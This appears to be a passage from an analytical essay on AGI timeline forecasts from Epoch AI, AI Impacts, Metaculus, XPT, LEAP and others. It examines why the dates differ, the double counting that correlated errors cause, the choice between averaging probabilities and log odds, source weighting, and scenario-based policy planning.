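If we exclude the question about occupations, the forecasts range from 2030 to about 2057 (LEAP's unconditional median), a spread of about 27 years. To see how much of this spread comes from real disagreement, we need to compare different groups' answers to nearly the same question.

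Epoch AI reports on people who volunteered to forecast AI progress in 2025. Their question defined high-level machine intelligence in almost the same words as AI Impacts does, and half of the respondents expected it by 2030. The AI Impacts researchers said 2042, which is 12 years later. Some of the volunteers may have been thinking only of mental work, since AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the definition as covering "every cognitive task".

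In October 2022, Metaculus users and the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast when AI would pass similar sets of four tests. The two groups' median dates were 20 years apart.

If forecasts would still differ by 12 to 20 of the 27 years after everyone answered the same question, definitions explain between a quarter and just over half of the range. The true share may be closer to the upper figure, because the 20-year difference comes from a time when most forecasters thought AGI was much further away. This rough estimate from two comparisons suggests that forecasters would still disagree widely even with better definitions.

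Interviews also show real disagreement. Researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues in 2025 largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually change from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how long it would take.

Sarma and colleagues think the central disagreement is whether larger versions of current systems can reach AGI or new methods will be needed. They expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such models to score higher on tests, so higher scores alone won't resolve the disagreement. It would be more useful to find out whether the models can handle problems unlike anything in their training data.

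### Do narrower tests give earlier dates?

Sarma and colleagues argue that platform dates are probably earlier than survey dates because platforms have to use narrow, checkable criteria.

The XPT allows a direct check because the same people forecast a narrow event (a system passing the four tests) and a broad one (Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists). Superforecasters gave the four tests a 25% chance by 2048 and Bostrom's affirmation 20.5% by 2050. Experts gave the four tests a 50% chance by 2046 and Bostrom's affirmation 45.5% by 2050. Both groups expected the narrow event sooner, as Sarma and colleagues would predict, but the differences are small.

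Who makes the forecast seems to matter much more than how narrow the criteria are. In 2022, the superforecasters' date for the four tests was 2060, the same as the AI Impacts researchers' date for machines that can do every task. If narrow criteria were the main reason for early dates, the superforecasters' date should have been closer to the 2040 that Metaculus users gave.

Epoch AI's survey of volunteers is consistent with this. They gave a date of 2030 for a very broad definition, earlier than Metaculus users have given for their narrower one. Sarma and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the effect, but it explains little of the gap between platforms and surveys.

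### Are the sources separate evidence?

Several sources moved their dates earlier after 2022. The AI Impacts date for AI performing every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2042 in December 2024. The Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved from 2040 in October 2022 to 2033 in February 2026. Sarma and colleagues write that this shift is stronger evidence because it appears consistently across independent methods.

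The methods differ, but the forecasters saw the same events, starting with the release of ChatGPT. They also read each other's forecasts. LEAP's panellists can see its published results, and Metaculus users can see the community's date before entering their own. Some people appear in more than one source. Epoch AI notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety chose its members partly for their performance on Metaculus. One of the group's leaders, Eli Lifland, later worked on *AI 2027*.

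Reviews of forecasts can add to the double counting. Sarma and colleagues support their conclusion with what they call an independent European assessment, which found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. But they say that assessment reviewed the same evidence, and their reference list shows that its publisher was RAND, which also published their review. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

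Forecasters can be right to move their dates in the same direction. If AI improved faster than expected, every sensible forecaster should have moved their date earlier. But when forecasters are wrong for the same reasons, averaging their dates leaves the shared error in place.

Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of the forecasts is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

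effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of four sources have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, averaging the four is only as useful as averaging 4/(1 + 3 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent sources. If each source's date is typically wrong by ten years, averaging four independent dates would cut the typical error to five years, but with a correlation of 0.7 it would only fall to 8.8 years.

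Adding more sources of the same kind barely helps. With r at 0.7, a thousand of them count as only about 1.4 independent sources. Two sources with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 1.7, so they provide more information than four with a correlation of 0.7. A reader who already has Metaculus and Samotsvety would therefore learn more from a group that had mostly ignored both, if it was about as reliable.

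The same correction applies to how much forecasters' agreement should raise confidence. Suppose four people each start by giving an event a 50% chance, then find evidence that raises their estimate to 60%. If they found four separate pieces of evidence, someone who knew all of it should put the chance at about 84%. If they all read the same article, the estimate should stay at 60%. With an effective number of 1.3, it should be about 63%.

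The 0.7 figure is a guess, because nobody can measure r for AGI dates before AGI arrives. The short-term record suggests that the correlation is high, since experts and superforecasters underestimated AI on the same four tests in the XPT. But it can't be perfect, because the groups' median dates for AGI differ by decades, and if AGI arrives in 2040, some will have been too early and others too late.

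### Averaging probabilities or log odds

After converting the forecasts to the same event and year, a reader can average the probabilities. Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds, called log odds, and convert the result back to a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 60% chance has odds of 1.5 and a 10% chance has odds of 0.11.

Suppose the forecast chance of AGI by some year is 60% from an executive, 10% from a survey, 35% from a panel and 45% from a platform (these numbers are invented). The average probability is (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.45)/4 = 0.375. The log odds are 0.41, −2.20, −0.62 and −0.20, and their average, −0.65, converts back to a probability of about 0.34.

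| Sources and weights (invented inputs) | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| All four, equal weights | 37.5% | 34% |
| Without the executive | 30% | 27% |
| Without the survey | 47% | 47% |
| Executive 10%, survey 20%, panel 40%, platform 30% | 35.5% | 33% |
| Survey 40%, the others 20% each | 32% | 28% |

The choice of averaging method changes the combined forecast by at most four percentage points here, while leaving out the survey raises it by at least nine. For forecasts like these, deciding which sources to include deserves more time than deciding how to average them.

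The choice of averaging method matters more when one forecast is extreme. If the survey's 10% were 1%, averaging the probabilities would still give 35%, but averaging the log odds would give the equivalent of 22%. The difference between 10% and 1% has a larger effect on the average of log odds, which is appropriate if the respondents meant 1% literally. If they typed 1% to mean "unlikely", averaging the probabilities distorts the result less.

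Adamczewski found that the plain average discounts extreme views. For the 2023 AI Impacts data, it gave roughly the same result as averaging log odds after raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every probability above 90% to 90%. He considers that an extreme adjustment, since the survey asked researchers for the years in which they would put the probability at 10% and 90%.

In its 2023 review of forecasts, Epoch AI took a weighted average of the probabilities from mathematical models of AI progress, weighting each model by the chance that its assumptions were right. For example, if a model with a 70% weight gives AGI a 20% chance and a model with a 30% weight gives it a 60% chance, the combined probability is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%. For people's overall judgements, Epoch AI averaged log odds instead, because those forecasters had already considered many models and other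 evidence. This distinction is sensible, although the result still depends on the weights.

### Weights that others have chosen

Eight Epoch AI staff members set the weights for that review by estimating how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on AGI. These are their weights for people's judgements:

| Forecast | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
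| Samotsvety | 40% | 24–55% | 60% |
| Metaculus | 23% | 14–40% | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI forecaster | 17% | 5–47% | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 12% | 2–25% | 44% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 round | 8% | 1–18% | 40% |

Epoch AI says most of its staff knew the work of Samotsvety and Metaculus and had relatively high trust in their forecasting. The staff disagreed more about the AI Impacts survey, partly because they rated its methods differently. The combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030 and 57% by 2050, with a median of 2045.

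Familiarity is a questionable reason for trust, because Epoch AI's staff belong to the same small field of AI forecasting as the people they rated most highly and may share some of their errors. Some of the forecasts also overlap. Cotra's personal forecast came from her own model of the computing power needed for AGI, and Epoch AI's staff gave that model half of the weight among the mathematical models. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review.

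Yet the weights made surprisingly little difference to the result. With equal weights, the chance by 2050 would have been about 53%. Swapping Samotsvety's weight (40%) with the AI Impacts survey's (8%) would have made it about 51%. Weights matter less when the forecasts are fairly similar.

They mattered much more for the mathematical models, whose estimates ranged from an 8% to a 47% chance by 2050. One of the more cautious models treats each year of AI research since the 1950s as a failed attempt and estimates from those failures how likely the next attempt is to succeed. It relies on different evidence from the other sources, but it makes little use of what present systems can do. Epoch AI's weighted average for the models was 27% by 2050, less than half the figure for people's judgements.

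80,000 Hours puts "some weight on all the groups" but doesn't give numerical weights. It values company leaders' view of upcoming systems but discounts their hype. It also values researchers' technical knowledge, though it finds their answers inconsistent. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect it much later.

That conclusion is easy to defend, but it is too vague to help someone choose between a plan that makes sense at a 10% chance and one that makes sense only at 40%. It also compares the dates by which each group put the chance at 25%, although the groups answered different questions in different years. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the review, says he would rather estimate the date himself from the factors that drive AI progress than rely mainly on expert opinion.

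Todd's October 2026 comparison would support different weights for short-term questions. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to give leaders more weight on what AI will be able to do next year, but a weak one for doing so on AGI, because people who start AI companies are still unusually likely to expect it early.

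### Choosing a source for the question

To forecast next year's capabilities, a reader could start with the recent trend and company leaders' predictions, allowing for developments to take up to three times as long as the leaders say. Short-term prediction markets are useful for narrow questions such as when a model will be released. LEAP is useful too, but its forecasts of AI test scores have so far been too low.

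The AI Impacts survey is useful for seeing the range of expert opinion because it has the largest sample and publishes individual answers. The spread of those answers shows how much experts disagree, which the median does not. LEAP is more recent, but its published date range for AGI reflects the typical panellist's uncertainty more than disagreement among panellists.

Metaculus is the best of these sources for seeing how forecasts react to a news event, because users can update their forecasts the same day. Its date can also move because time has passed or because people have reaffirmed old forecasts, so it helps to compare the date just before the event with the date a few days later, and to check whether the 25% date moved too. AGI contracts are too thinly traded to show the reaction reliably, and economists disagree about which way bond yields should move.

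Someone who has to plan for several possible dates needs a probability distribution. LEAP's is the most useful. It gives AGI a 25% chance by about 2042 and a 50% chance by about 2057, after conversion, and a 20% chance that most of the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasts from Hassabis and Metaculus users add a date in the early 2030s to plan for, which LEAP's experts consider unlikely but people with relevant knowledge take seriously.

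### Planning with scenarios

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should use forecasts to build scenarios instead of trying to agree on a date. They compare this to military planning, where a government prepares for a conflict over Taiwan even if it thinks one is unlikely, because the consequences would be severe and preparations take years. It could likewise ask what it would need if AGI arrived in 2030, in 2050, or only after long stagnation.

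This approach shows which preparations are useful in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues count technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems among these. Whether other measures make sense depends on when AGI might arrive. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if it could come soon, while waiting to see how jobs change is reasonable only if there will be time to react.

It also helps officials notice their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 wargames in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. They suggest that planners who assume a late date should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. They don't want these signs to trigger policies automatically, because AI has already passed many milestones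 that once seemed remarkable, and the importance of those milestones was hard to judge in advance.

They also object that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of AGI by 2035 with and without a limit on computing power. That would be an improvement, but it would give officials more probabilities to work with.

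Officials can't decide from scenarios alone how much to spend preparing for each one. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that planners could justify almost any precaution by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe, and that money spent on precautions isn't available for present problems. To weigh the two, officials need at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is.

Suppose a government department could spend £20 million on a retraining system that would save £200 million if AGI arrived by 2039. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 20/200, or 10%. LEAP's experts give a chance of about 20%, and the other groups that forecast AGI or machines able to do every task give higher chances. The department can therefore go ahead without deciding which source to trust.

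If the system cost £70 million, the chance would have to be above 35% to justify the spending. The LEAP experts' forecast would count against the spending and the AI Impacts researchers' forecast would support it, so the department would have to decide how much weight to give each. If it paid for the system without naming a probability, it would still be acting as if the chance were above 35%, but nobody could challenge that estimate or revise it when new forecasts came out.
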